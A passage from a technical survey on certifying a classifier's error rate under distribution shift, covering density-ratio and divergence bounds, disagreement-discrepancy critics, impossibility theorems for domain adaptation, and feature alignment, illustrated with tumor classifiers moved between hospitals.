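R_Q ≤ ½d_Q + exp(((α−1)/α) · D_α(Q‖P)) · e_P^((α−1)/α) + η.

Here d_Q is the disagreement under Q and e_P is the probability under P that both models are wrong. The divergence is computed only over the region that P covers, and η accounts for the worst possible errors on deployment data outside that region. With a single fixed model and no deployment data outside the region, d_Q and η are zero and the bound reduces to the earlier one.

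The disagreement term is hard to make small enough for rare failures, because certifying a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ requires the two models to disagree on at most one deployment input in 50,000. Germain and colleagues also treat the divergence as a setting to tune in a learning algorithm rather than estimating it. This is reasonable for training a better classifier, but it doesn't give a vendor a number to certify.

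### The cost of knowing the rate under P

The calculations so far took P(A) = 10⁻⁶ as known. If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For that probability to be at most 5% when p is 10⁻⁶, n must be at least ln 20 / 10⁻⁶, or about 3 million. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million trials.

For each kind of knowledge about the shift, the last column of the next table gives the number of failure-free trials under P that would certify a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁶ under Q.

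| What the vendor knows | Limit on Q(A) if P(A) = 10⁻⁶ | Trials needed to certify Q(A) ≤ 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.000001 | 3 million |
| Density ratio at most 10 | 0.00001 | 30 million |
| χ²(Q‖P) at most 1 | 0.0010 | 3 trillion |
| D(Q‖P) at most 0.1 nats | 0.012 | More than e^100,000 |
| Total variation at most 0.01 | 0.010 | No number is enough |

The trials must also be independent. A failure-free test on 302,436 patches, the size of the Camelyon17-WILDS training set, would certify a failure rate of at most 0.001% if the patches were independent. If only the 30 slides they came from are independent, it would certify at most 9.5%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats this problem with a Bayesian method. The assessor states how confident they already are that the system meets its engineering goal, and the method finds the most pessimistic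 prior distribution consistent with that statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies the approach to autonomous vehicles, warns that no prior is the most pessimistic for every question. A prior that is pessimistic about the expected failure rate can be optimistic about the chance of meeting a required limit.

### When a bounded density ratio is credible

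Assuming a density ratio of at most 10 means assuming that no kind of case is more than 10 times as common in deployment as in training, including kinds too rare to appear in the training data. Comparing samples of ordinary size cannot test this assumption, because an event with probability 10⁻⁶ under P appears about once in a million draws. Justifying it requires knowing how the deployment data arise.

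Label shift can provide such knowledge, since the density ratio is then the ratio of the class proportions. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) uses the largest of these ratios and their second moment to bound the error of a weighted estimate. If Mount Sinai and NIH differed only in how common pneumonia is, the ratio for a system moved from Mount Sinai to NIH would be at most 0.988/0.658 ≈ 1.5. In the opposite direction, the largest ratio would be 0.342/0.012 = 28.5, and a one-in-a-million failure could become about one in 35,000.

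The assumption is also reasonable when Q is a known part of P. If a clinic's patients are a subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the training population, and the distribution within the subgroup is unchanged, the ratio cannot exceed 10. The system's design can also limit the ratio. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n outputs from P and keeps one, so no outcome can become more than n times as likely.

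Many small changes make the assumption harder to defend, because density ratios multiply across independent features. If ten such features can each become twice as common, the ratio can reach 1,024. Someone who searches for inputs that make the system fail can raise the ratio on A far higher, up to a million for a one-in-a-million failure. A new scanner that produces colors never seen in training makes the ratio infinite.

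A vendor may be able to defend the limit for most cases but not all. Liu, Fan and Gündüz prove a bound that suits this situation. For any γ ≥ 1,

Q(A) ≤ γ · P(A) + E_γ(Q‖P),

where E_γ is the total amount by which q exceeds γp. At γ = 1 it is the total variation, and it is zero when the density ratio never exceeds γ. Suppose the ratio is at most 10 except for 0.1% of deployment inputs, which are of an entirely new kind. The limit for a one-in-a-million failure is then 0.00001 + 0.001, so the new inputs account for 99% of it. If the system could recognize and refuse 99 out of 100 of them, the limit would fall to 0.00002, but the vendor would have to justify that detection rate for inputs that nobody has yet seen.

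## Estimating the shift from unlabeled deployment data

The bounds so far treat the divergence between P and Q as known. In practice, a vendor is more likely to have a few thousand unlabeled pathology images from the new hospital. A guarantee requires an upper bound on how far the input distributions differ, and for some divergences it is impossible to get one from any sample.

### Which divergences a sample can limit

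Suppose a procedure takes m images from each hospital and returns a number that is at least D(Q‖P) with 95% probability, whatever P and Q are. Let P and Q be identical, so D(Q‖P) = 0. Now move 1/m² of Q's mass to a single new image that has probability zero under P, and call the result Q′. D(Q′‖P) is infinite, so the procedure must return infinity at least 95% of the time when the data come from Q′.

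However, m draws from Q′ include the new image with probability at most m × 1/m² = 1/m. If they don't include it, the sample has the same distribution as one from Q. So the procedure must also return infinity under Q with probability at least 0.95 − 1/m, which is 94.99% for 10,000 images. It is valid only because it almost always gives a useless answer, even when the two hospitals are identical. The same argument works for D(P‖Q) if we move a little of P's mass to an image that Q lacks.

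This change would raise the total variation by only 1/m², but total variation has a similar problem. Suppose there are 10¹² possible images. If both hospitals draw uniformly from all of them, the total variation is 0. If a random split gives each hospital its own half, it is 1. With 10,000 images from each hospital, the chance that any image appears twice is about 1 in 5,000 in both cases. Without a repeat, we cannot tell from the samples which case holds, so a valid upper limit on the total variation must nearly always be 1. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, rejected total variation because finite samples cannot determine it for real-valued data.

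Wasserstein distance on a bounded domain, by contrast, can be bounded from above using samples, because moving a small amount of probability mass changes it only slightly. If each input is one number between 0 and 1, the distance between P and a sample of m draws from it averages at most 1/(2√m), or 0.005 for 10,000 draws. The vendor can get a valid upper limit on the distance between the two distributions by measuring the distance between the two samples, then adding 1/(2√m) for each sample and a margin for chance.

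The allowance grows quickly with dimension. Suppose images have 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the distance between two images is the largest change in any pixel, which is at most 1. The images within distance r of a given image fill at most (2r)^784 of the space. If P is uniform, 10,000 samples therefore leave 99.9% of its mass more than 0.49 away from every sampled image. Two samples of this size from the same hospital would appear at least 0.489 apart on average, although the true distance is zero. Reducing this error to 0.1 would take more than 10³⁰⁰ images. Real images vary in far fewer ways than uniform noise, so the estimate converges faster, but a vendor who relies on this has to justify it.

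### Training a classifier to recognize the hospital

A lower limit on total variation is much easier to get. Train a classifier to recognize which hospital an image comes from, and let A be the set of images that it assigns to the new one. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracies at the two hospitals, ½(Q(A) + 1 − P(A)). Because A is a single event, this gives a lower limit on total variation:

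TV(P,Q) ≥ Q(A) − P(A) = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

With 10,000 held-out images from each hospital, the margin for sampling error is 0.017 at 95% confidence.

This test can show that a guarantee is vacuous. The tumor classifier has an error rate of 0.034 at its training hospitals, so a total variation above 0.466 raises the upper bound on its deployment error rate above 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss. A hospital detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.742 on those held-out images is enough to establish this.

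The test gives no guarantee, because a detector may do no better than chance even when the hospitals differ. Ben-David and colleagues used linear detectors, for which even approximating the lowest achievable error is NP-hard. They therefore minimized a convex substitute for the error, and they note that the result gives no valid upper bound on the error under Q.

Their experiment also shows that total variation may be a poor guide to a particular model's performance. They studied a part-of-speech tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* text and used on biomedical abstracts. With the original three million word features, the distance estimated using the detector was 1.796 out of a maximum of 2, which corresponds to a total variation of about 0.90. But the tagger's error rate on the abstracts was 25.3%.

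### Counting only disagreements between models

Total variation is so hard to limit because it covers every possible event. A model's error rate depends on only one event, the set of inputs where the model is wrong. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, use a divergence restricted to events that the model class can produce. Let dis_P(w,w′) be the probability under P that models w and w′ give different answers, which anyone can estimate without labels. Let w* be the model with the smallest sum of risks under P and Q. That sum is the joint error λ*. For the 0–1 loss, the triangle inequality gives

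R_Q(w) ≤ dis_Q(w,w*) + R_Q(w*)

dis_P(w,w*) ≤ R_P(w) + R_P(w*).

It remains to compare the two disagreement rates. Since w* is unknown, the bound uses the largest value of |dis_Q(w,w′) − dis_P(w,w′)| over all pairs of models in the class. This is the HΔH-divergence, which some papers define as twice as large. Combining the steps gives

R_Q(w) ≤ R_P(w) + HΔH-divergence + λ*.

The 2006 paper measured the distance on regions where a single model predicts the positive class. Its proof has a gap, because the region where two models disagree may not be such a region.

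We can estimate the HΔH-divergence from samples because a limited class of classifiers produces a limited set of disagreement regions. For example, 100 tumor classifiers form 4,950 pairs. For each pair, we estimate how much the rate of disagreement differs between two hospitals. With 10,000 images from each hospital, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that all 4,950 estimates are within 0.035 of the truth at once. This holds even if every image can be traced to its hospital.

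For an infinite class, the margin depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers on 200 features have a VC dimension of 201. The 2006 paper's simpler distance is at most 2, and for these classifiers its formula gives a margin of 1.79 with 10,000 independent examples from each side and 0.30 with 500,000.

The restriction no longer helps when the class is very flexible. Suppose the class contains one model that labels every image "no tumor" and another that labels an image "tumor" exactly when it classifies the image as coming from the new hospital. These two disagree on almost every image from Q and almost none from P, so the HΔH-divergence is close to 1. A network like the one Zech and colleagues trained to recognize hospitals would serve as the second model.

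The joint error λ* accounts for differences in labeling, which unlabeled images cannot show. Suppose two hospitals see the same distribution of images, but their pathologists label 10% of them differently. The HΔH-divergence is zero, but on every disputed image any model is wrong by one hospital's labels or the other's, so λ* is at least 0.10. Enlarging the hypothesis class can reduce λ* when no small model fits both hospitals, but it can also increase the divergence. Calculating λ* requires labels from Q, and unlabeled data alone cannot show that it is small.

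### Other losses and other divergences

The same argument works for other losses that satisfy the triangle inequality. In *Domain Adaptation*, Mansour and colleagues (2009) replace the disagreement rate with the expected loss between two models' predictions. Their discrepancy distance is the largest change in this expected loss between P and Q. They bound the error in estimating this distance using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a model class can fit random noise.

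PAC-Bayes theory replaces the worst pair of models with a randomly drawn pair. Subtracting Germain and colleagues' identity for the average risk under P from the same identity under Q gives

average R_Q − average R_P = ½(d_Q − d_P) + (e_Q − e_P).

The absolute difference |d_Q − d_P| is the domain disagreement. If two random models disagree on 4% of images at the old hospital and 20% at the new one, the domain disagreement is 0.16, and half of it, 0.08, enters the bound. It is easier to compute than the HΔH-divergence because it doesn't require a search over pairs of models. But estimating the change in how often both models are wrong, e_Q − e_P, requires labels from Q, as estimating λ* does.

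Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, apply the restriction to f-divergences. For KL divergence, they restrict the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to functions g of the form t·ℓ(w,w′), where w is the model under study, w′ is any other model in the class and t is any number. The resulting f-domain discrepancy, written D_w(Q‖P) here, is the largest value of E_Q[g] − ln E_P[exp(g)] over these functions. It cannot exceed the full divergence because the maximum covers fewer functions. For a loss between 0 and 1, their bound is

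R_Q(w) ≤ R_P(w) + √(2D_w(Q‖P)) + λ*.

With the 0–1 loss, choosing the best t turns the formula into the binary KL divergence between the two disagreement rates, and D_w is the largest such divergence over w′. If the largest value comes from a model that disagrees with w on 3% of inputs under P and 20% under Q, D_w is 0.225 nats. The shift term is then 0.67, although the disagreement rate rose by only 0.17. Using Pinsker's inequality would halve the term to 0.34.

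The discrepancy is infinite if any w′ agrees with w everywhere under P and disagrees with it anywhere under Q. Wang and Mao's estimation error also grows in proportion to the best t, which is infinite in that case. This can easily happen when the class is flexible and a scanner produces new colors.

In *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*, Acuna, Zhang and colleagues (2021) defined an earlier version of the discrepancy with an absolute value and stated that it never exceeds the corresponding f-divergence. Wang and Mao show that the argument fails. For KL divergence, the earlier definition gives a discrepancy of at least 1/e ≈ 0.37 between two identical distributions, even though their KL divergence is zero.

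Wang and Mao's experiments train models to keep both the error under P and the discrepancy small. Their best version adds the KL terms in both directions. Averaged over the tasks in each benchmark, its accuracy under Q was:

| Benchmark | No adaptation | Acuna and colleagues | Wang and Mao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31, photographs of office objects | 76.1% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| Office-Home, objects in four visual styles | 46.1% | 68.5% | 70.2% |
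| Handwritten digits | not given | 96.3% | 97.1% |

These results support using the discrepancy as a training objective. They give little evidence of how tight a guarantee based on it would be, because they do not include a comparison between the bound and the error it is meant to limit.

### Training a critic against one model

The HΔH-divergence considers every pair of models, but a hospital installs only one. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, fix that model w and search for a single opponent c, called the critic. Their disagreement discrepancy is

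Δ(w,c) = dis_Q(w,c) − dis_P(w,c).

If the critic were the true labeling rule, this would equal the shift gap R_Q(w) − R_P(w). The true rule is unknown under Q, so the method searches for a critic that makes w appear at least as bad as it is.

The vendor freezes the model and adds a new linear layer, the critic, which takes as input either the model's internal features or its logits (the scores the model gives each class). The vendor trains the critic to give the same answers as the model on images from P and different answers on images from Q. The loss on images from Q is ln(1 + exp(s − s̄)), where s is the critic's score for the model's answer and s̄ is the average of its scores for the other classes. The vendor repeats the training from several starting points and keeps the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.

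The last step is to add the terms. With n held-out labeled examples from P and m unlabeled ones from Q, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the critic's true discrepancy is at least the shift gap:

R_Q(w) ≤ L_V(w) + Δ̂(w,c) + √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / 2nm).

Here Δ̂ is the discrepancy on the held-out data. Suppose a critic disagrees with the tumor classifier on 2% of images at the training hospitals and 35% at the worse new hospital, so Δ̂ = 0.33. With 10,000 images from each side and 95% confidence, the upper limit on the classifier's error rate at the new hospital is 0.034 + 0.33 + 0.027 = 0.391. Its actual error rate there is 0.327, so this would be a useful guarantee.

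Any critic's discrepancy is at most the total variation, because the inputs on which it disagrees with w form a single event. It can be much smaller if no linear critic exploits the difference between the hospitals. Rosenfeld and Garg give an example where a straight line separates P from Q perfectly, so the HΔH-divergence is 1, but the largest critic discrepancy is about 0.5.

Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that the assumption about the critic is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. They argue that nobody chose the true labels to make this particular model fail. If every simple rule that fits the labels under P implies a low error under Q, they consider a low error more likely than a very complicated true rule. This argument is plausible when only the images change, but weaker when the new hospital also labels differently. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) make this explicit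 by deriving a version of the bound with λ* added, which disappears only under the assumption that both distributions share one labeling rule.

### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets, including Camelyon17, satellite photographs and several sets of everyday objects. They aimed for 99% confidence and compared the method with others that estimate accuracy from the model's confidence in its predictions. The table includes two of these other methods and separates ordinary training from domain-adversarial training, which penalizes features that reveal whether an input comes from P or Q.

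| Method | Average error of the predicted accuracy, ordinary training | Share of cases where the limit held, ordinary training | Share of cases where the limit held, domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 0.281 | 100% | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 0.150 | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Critic on logits, no sampling margin | 0.083 | 75.6% | 41.7% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.067 | 30.0% | 18.3% |
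| Average confidence | 0.106 | 12.2% | 1.7% |

The confidence-based methods were too optimistic in at least 70% of cases, whereas one might expect about half from methods that aim for a good estimate rather than a limit. Rosenfeld and Garg also corrected them with an adjustment learned on the other datasets, but the corrected methods still fell short of the intended coverage, and their predictions were less accurate than the critic's.

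Some of the critic's average error comes from small samples. A few shifts had test sets as small as 68 images, which makes the sampling margin alone at least 0.18.

Domain-adversarial training causes failures because it suppresses critics even if the model's errors remain. A critic with discrepancy Δ also yields a detector that tells P from Q with balanced accuracy (1 + Δ)/2, so training that suppresses detectors also suppresses critics. A vendor who has aligned the two hospitals' features in this way should not rely on the logit version of the bound.

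The 98.9% success rate was measured on benchmark shifts, most of them in photographs. It would apply to a new hospital only if the shift there resembled a random draw from those shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg prefer logits to features because logits give a tighter bound that still held in nearly all their ordinary cases, but using logits also shrinks the set of critics, which makes the assumption stronger.

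Mishra and Liu tried to tighten the bound further. Where P and Q overlap, the critic's two training goals conflict, because it has to agree with the model on some images and disagree on similar ones. They therefore trained a classifier to distinguish P from Q and gave less weight to disagreement on images from Q that look as if they came from P. With logits and ordinary training, the average error of the predicted accuracy fell from 0.153 to 0.119, but the share of cases where the bound held also fell, from 98.9% to 93.4%. This loss of reliability outweighs the gain in accuracy, since the bound is nominally guaranteed to hold 99% of the time.

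The method also assumes that, within the overlap, the model's errors contribute no more to its risk under Q than under P. A change in case mix can violate this assumption, even if the images look the same at both hospitals. Suppose a kind of tumor makes up 1% of images at the old hospital (P) and 20% at the new one (Q), and the model misses half of them. These errors contribute 0.005 to the risk under P and 0.10 to the risk under Q.

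### When training finds too weak a critic

If the critic doesn't reach the largest possible discrepancy, the bound looks tighter than it should and may be invalid. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, show that Rosenfeld and Garg's training loss can cause this shortfall when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic.

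The critic should disagree with the model on an image whose density under P is r times its density under Q, with r below 1, because disagreement there adds more under Q than it subtracts under P. When the critic assigns equal probability to all K classes, the agreement loss pulls it toward the model's answer with strength r(1 − 1/K), while the disagreement loss pushes it away with strength ½. The pull is stronger whenever r exceeds K/(2K − 2), which is 0.56 for ten classes. On images with r between 0.56 and 1, the critic that minimizes the loss therefore agrees with the model when it should disagree. The tumor classifier is not affected because the threshold for two classes is 1.

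Marchant and colleagues replace the disagreement loss with −ln(1 − σ), where σ is the probability the critic gives to the model's answer. The best σ is r/(1 + r), which is below ½ when r is below 1. They state that this makes the training objective consistent for any number of classes, meaning fully minimizing it also maximizes the true discrepancy.

Their proof has a gap, however. It assumes that the critic picks the model's answer only if σ is above ½, but with more than two classes, a probability below ½ can still be the largest. For example, with ten classes and r = 0.8, the best σ is 0.44. If the other nine classes share the rest equally, each gets about 0.06, so the critic still agrees with the model. One could close the gap by counting the critic as disagreeing whenever σ is below ½ and giving it the most probable other class as its answer.

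The new loss nevertheless helped in practice. In a replication covering 130 combinations of shift and model, it gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. Among models with domain-adversarial training, the number of invalid bounds fell from 13 to 6. With either loss, the bound still failed more often than its confidence level allowed when the vendor set that level very high.

A larger discrepancy also means a higher limit on the error rate. The following results come from a second experiment with ordinary training and critics on logits:

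| Shift | Actual error rate | Limit with the original loss | Limit with the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a newly collected test set | 0.093 | 0.194 | 0.287 |
| Satellite images to later years | 0.415 | 0.712 | 0.883 |
| Entity-13 to other kinds of the same objects | 0.465 | 0.484 | 0.442 |
| CIFAR-100 to images with altered contrast | 0.330 | 0.942 | 1.000 |
| Wildlife photographs to new cameras | 0.265 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

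The bound computed with the new loss was vacuous for every shift tested on CIFAR-100, Office-Home and the wildlife photographs, and on Entity-13 it was below the actual error rate. Marchant and colleagues ran each case only once and warn against comparing individual rows, but the vacuous results recur across three datasets.

They also altered some of the images from Q to make the bound fail, changing each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. With half of the images altered, the actual error rate on the new CIFAR-10 test set was 0.357, above the limits of 0.202 with the original loss and 0.285 with the new one. The argument that nobody chose the labels to make the model fail does not apply when someone can choose the images.

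Critics can also be used to raise an alarm, which takes far less data than computing a bound. Marchant and colleagues use a test from Ginsberg and colleagues that trains a critic on a handful of new patients and raises an alarm if it disagrees with the model more often than critics trained on fresh data from P do. On heart disease records with five levels of severity, the AUC for detecting a harmful shift from ten patients was 0.908 with the new loss and 0.821 with the earlier one. With 50 patients, both were above 0.99. As with the hospital detector, the absence of an alarm does not give an upper bound on the error rate.

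## What unlabeled deployment data cannot show

Both the HΔH bound and the critic's bound rest on an assumption about the labels at the new hospital. Unlabeled images cannot test that assumption, however many there are. The chain rule for KL divergence shows why. In Wang and Mao's version of the bound, a loss between 0 and M satisfies

|R_Q(w) − R_P(w)| ≤ M √((D(Q_X‖P_X) + D(Q_{Y|X}‖P_{Y|X})) / 2).

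The divergence D(Q_X‖P_X) compares the distributions of images, and D(Q_{Y|X}‖P_{Y|X}) compares the distributions of labels given the images. An unlabeled sample from Q is drawn from Q_X alone, which does not depend on how the images are labeled, so even an infinite sample carries no information about the second divergence.

Developers sometimes replace the missing labels with pseudo-labels, which are the model's own answers on deployment images. If the model has learned the label probabilities under P correctly, the pseudo-labels follow the same probabilities, so the label part computed from them is zero. Wang and Mao point out that the true value can still be infinite, which happens if the model gives probability zero to a label that occurs at the new hospital.

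### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose half of the new hospital's images come from a scanner whose colors never occur in training. In one possible world, some rule gives these images their labels. In another, those labels are all reversed and everything else is the same. The developer's labeled images from P and unlabeled images from Q have the same distribution in both worlds, so any method behaves identically in both.

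Each answer on a new-scanner image is right in exactly one of the two worlds. If a model's error rate on these images is a in one world, it is 1 − a in the other, so an upper limit below ½ is false in at least one of them. A procedure that is valid with 95% confidence in both worlds can return such a limit at most 10% of the time. If the tumor classifier keeps its error rate of 0.034 on the familiar half of the images, the upper limit on its overall error rate cannot be below 0.017 + 0.25 = 0.267.

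Both worlds are consistent with covariate shift. It requires the label probabilities to stay the same only for images that occur under both distributions, and the new colors occur only under Q.

The same argument applies when only some of the labels differ. If two labeling rules both fit the data and disagree on a share s of deployment images, the model's error rates under the two rules add up to at least s, so at least one of them is s/2 or more. No method can then certify an error rate below s/2. For example, if either of two pathologists might set the labels at the new hospital, and they disagree on 10% of images, no method can certify an error rate below 5%.

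### Why covariate shift is not enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) turns this kind of argument into theorems about every algorithm that learns from labeled data from P and unlabeled data from Q. It examines three common assumptions: a small HΔH-divergence, a small joint error λ*, and covariate shift. A small divergence and a small λ* are sufficient together because they keep R_Q close to R_P for every model in the class. The theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either one.

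An example with 2,000 points, numbered in order along a line, shows why λ* must be small. P is uniform over the odd-numbered points, which all have label 0, and Q is uniform over the even-numbered points. The models are thresholds that output 1 below a cutoff and 0 above it. Any two thresholds disagree on an interval. Because the points alternate, every interval contains almost equal shares of P and Q, so the HΔH-divergence is only 0.001. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs under both distributions.

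The developer's data would be the same whether the even points all have label 0 or all have label 1. If they have label 1, λ* is 1. Ben-David and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any sample sizes, one of the two labelings gives an error rate of at least ½ under Q with probability at least ½, even though a perfect threshold for Q exists in both cases.

Large images behave like the alternating points, because the same image almost never appears in both samples. As Ben-David and colleagues note, any pattern of labels in the two samples is then consistent with covariate shift. Giving each missing point a tiny probability under P would make the supports overlap, but it would not help a developer whose sample is too small to include those points.

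Another construction shows why the divergence must also be small. Suppose that under P, image scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 except for scores between 0.85 and 0.95, where it is 0. Under Q, all scores are above 0.95. If these images have label 1, the rule that always answers 1 makes no errors under Q and errs on 10% of images under P. If they have label 0, the rule that answers 1 below 0.85 and 0 above it makes no errors under Q and errs on 5% under P. So λ* is at most 0.10 in either case, but the HΔH-divergence is 0.95 and the developer cannot tell which case is true. Covariate shift holds in both cases if we alternate the points above 0.95 as before.

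This example also illustrates their warning about reweighting the training data to resemble Q. Ordinary training chooses the cutoff at 0.85, which has the lowest error under P. Reweighting concentrates on training images with scores above 0.95, which all have label 1, so it chooses the rule that always predicts 1. This cuts the error rate under Q from 100% to zero if the deployment labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0. Reweighting relies on similar images having similar labels at both hospitals, and the unlabeled images do not show whether this holds.

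### When the samples are too small

Even a low upper limit on the density ratio does not guarantee successful adaptation. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012), Ben-David and Urner assume covariate shift, a strong relationship between P and Q, and a small model class that contains a perfect rule for Q. They show that the total sample needed still grows without bound as the number of possible inputs grows.

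In one example, P is uniform over 10¹² possible images, a random half of which have label 1. Q is uniform over the images with one of the two labels, but the developer doesn't know which. The density ratio never exceeds 2, and one of the two constant rules makes no errors under Q. To find out which, the developer needs an image that appears in both samples. With 10,000 images from each hospital, the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000. The margins that Cortes and colleagues derived for importance weighting don't help, because using them requires knowing each image's density ratio.

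The product of the two sample sizes must be around 10¹² here, so a thousand labeled images would be enough if the developer also had a billion unlabeled ones. Ben-David and Urner likewise show that, in some settings, most of the large sample can be unlabeled data from Q. Unlabeled data are therefore useful when the assumptions hold, but Urner (2013) concludes in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* that reweighting methods in general need unrealistically large samples.

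### When the data determine the error rate

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) show that measuring an existing model's error rate is no easier than learning a good model, at least for a method that must work for every classifier. Even with perfect knowledge of P and Q_X, such a method can determine accuracy under Q only if the assumptions allow exactly one Q_{Y|X}.

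Suppose there are two labels, 0 and 1, and two different laws for the labels fit everything the developer knows. A classifier that answers 1 wherever the first law makes label 1 more probable than the second law does, and 0 elsewhere, is more accurate under the first law than under the second, so the data do not determine its accuracy. Conversely, if only one law fits, that law determines the accuracy of every classifier.

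The same unlabeled data can give different estimates of a model's error rate under different assumptions. Suppose half of the training patients have pneumonia, and a dark patch appears on the X-rays of 90% of patients with pneumonia and 30% of the others. A model that diagnoses pneumonia whenever it finds the patch has an error rate of 0.20 on the training patients. At a new hospital, 36% of X-rays show the patch.

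| Assumption | Implied pneumonia rate at the new hospital | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: the patch means the same as before | 35% | 0.17 |
| Label shift: pneumonia looks the same as before | 10% | 0.28 |

The model has improved under one assumption and become worse under the other. More unlabeled X-rays would only make the 36% figure more precise, but knowing roughly how common pneumonia is at the new hospital would rule out at least one of the assumptions.

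Garg and colleagues make the same point with two normal distributions. They state that the two error rates differ for every classifier, but if both classes are equally common in training, a classifier that splits at the midpoint has the same error rate under both assumptions. Their impossibility result still holds because it requires only that the rates differ for some classifiers.

The same limit applies to average thresholded confidence, the method Garg et al. proposed. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation cases below it equals the error rate under P, then uses the share of deployment cases below that threshold as the estimated error rate. In their experiments, its accuracy estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods, but they acknowledge that it must fail for some shifts. In Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, it usually overestimated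 accuracy.

A system that returns several possible labels has the same problem. Suppose a hospital wants the returned labels to include the true one for at least 90% of tumors and at least 90% of healthy images. Of the hospital's images, 10% are familiar-looking tumors, 80% are familiar healthy tissue and 10% are of an unfamiliar kind. If the unfamiliar images are tumors, they make up half of all tumors, so the system must include "tumor" among the labels for at least 80% of them. If they are healthy, all of those "tumor" labels are false alarms.

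Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. When two possible label laws conflict in this way, any label-free rule that covers every class under both, even a randomized one, must return larger sets than necessary under one of them. A system can guarantee coverage by always listing every label, but that gives the hospital no information.

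One objection to these results is that they concern the worst case, which may be very unlikely. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, therefore assign probabilities to the possible combinations of P, Q and labeling rule, and study the average error. The best method gives each input its most probable label, and its expected error is

1 − E_Q[max_y ρ(y|X)],

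where ρ(y|x) is the probability of label y for input x, given the data.

In the new-scanner example, suppose the developer is 90% sure that the labels follow a particular rule and not its reverse. The expected error from those images is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 in the worst case. Infinite data would not reduce this expected error, because they reveal the labeling rule only for inputs that occur under P. The 90% also has to come from outside the data. The 0.05 is an average over two possible outcomes, and the hospital will experience only one of them, either no errors on these images (90% chance) or errors on all of them (10% chance).

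Dong and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the error from the average entropy of ρ, which measures how uncertain the labels remain. For two labels the limit is U²/4 + e², where U is that entropy in bits and e is the lowest achievable error. Here the limit is 0.016, well below the exact value of 0.05.

### Making the two hospitals look alike

Developers can also try to remove the shift by training a network whose internal features have the same distribution at both hospitals. The bound then applies to the features T instead of the images. Aligning the features this way reduces D(Q_T‖P_T), but D(Q_{Y|T}‖P_{Y|T}) remains unknown.

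Turning the images into features cannot increase the KL divergence between the joint distributions of inputs and labels, so the sum of the two parts cannot rise, but the label part can. For example, under covariate shift the label part is zero for the original images. If the features are constant, they are perfectly aligned, but the label part becomes the divergence between the two hospitals' label proportions.

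Alignment can still work very well. The next table shows the percentage of digits classified correctly at each angle in Wang and Mao's rotated-digit tests, averaged over three runs. Every method except plain training also used unlabeled rotated digits.

| Method | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 97.5 | 84.1 | 53.9 | 34.2 | 22.3 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 97.3 | 90.6 | 68.7 | 30.8 | 19.0 |
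| KL alignment | 97.8 | 97.1 | 93.4 | 75.5 | 68.1 |
| KL alignment with gradient penalty | 98.2 | 96.9 | 95.0 | 88.0 | 78.1 |

KL alignment with a gradient penalty raised accuracy on digits rotated by 75 degrees from 22.3% to 78.1%. But Wang and Mao used labeled rotated digits to choose among models, so a developer without such labels might have got a worse model. Domain-adversarial training is also meant to align the features, but it did worse than no alignment at 60 and 75 degrees.

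The task also suits alignment because rotation leaves the proportions of the ten digits essentially unchanged, and a network can in principle match each rotated digit to its upright form. The experimenters knew this from how they had made the data.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which perfect alignment causes complete failure. Under P, inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −0.5. Under Q, inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1.5. A rule that outputs 1 only between −0.5 and 1.5 labels every input from both distributions correctly, so λ* is zero for any hypothesis class that contains this rule.

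Adding 1 to every input from P and subtracting 1 from every input from Q aligns the two distributions. Both become uniform between 0 and 1, so no test on unlabeled features can tell them apart. But the label is now 1 above 0.5 under P and 1 below 0.5 under Q. Every model's two error rates therefore add up to 1, which means that alignment has raised λ* from 0 to 1 and that a model with no errors under P is wrong on every input from Q.

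Mapping each deployment input x to 2 − x instead would have worked. This alignment also produces a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and it puts label 1 above 0.5, as under P. The developer would see the same feature distributions and perfect training accuracy with either alignment, but the deployment error rate is 0 with this one and 1 with the other.

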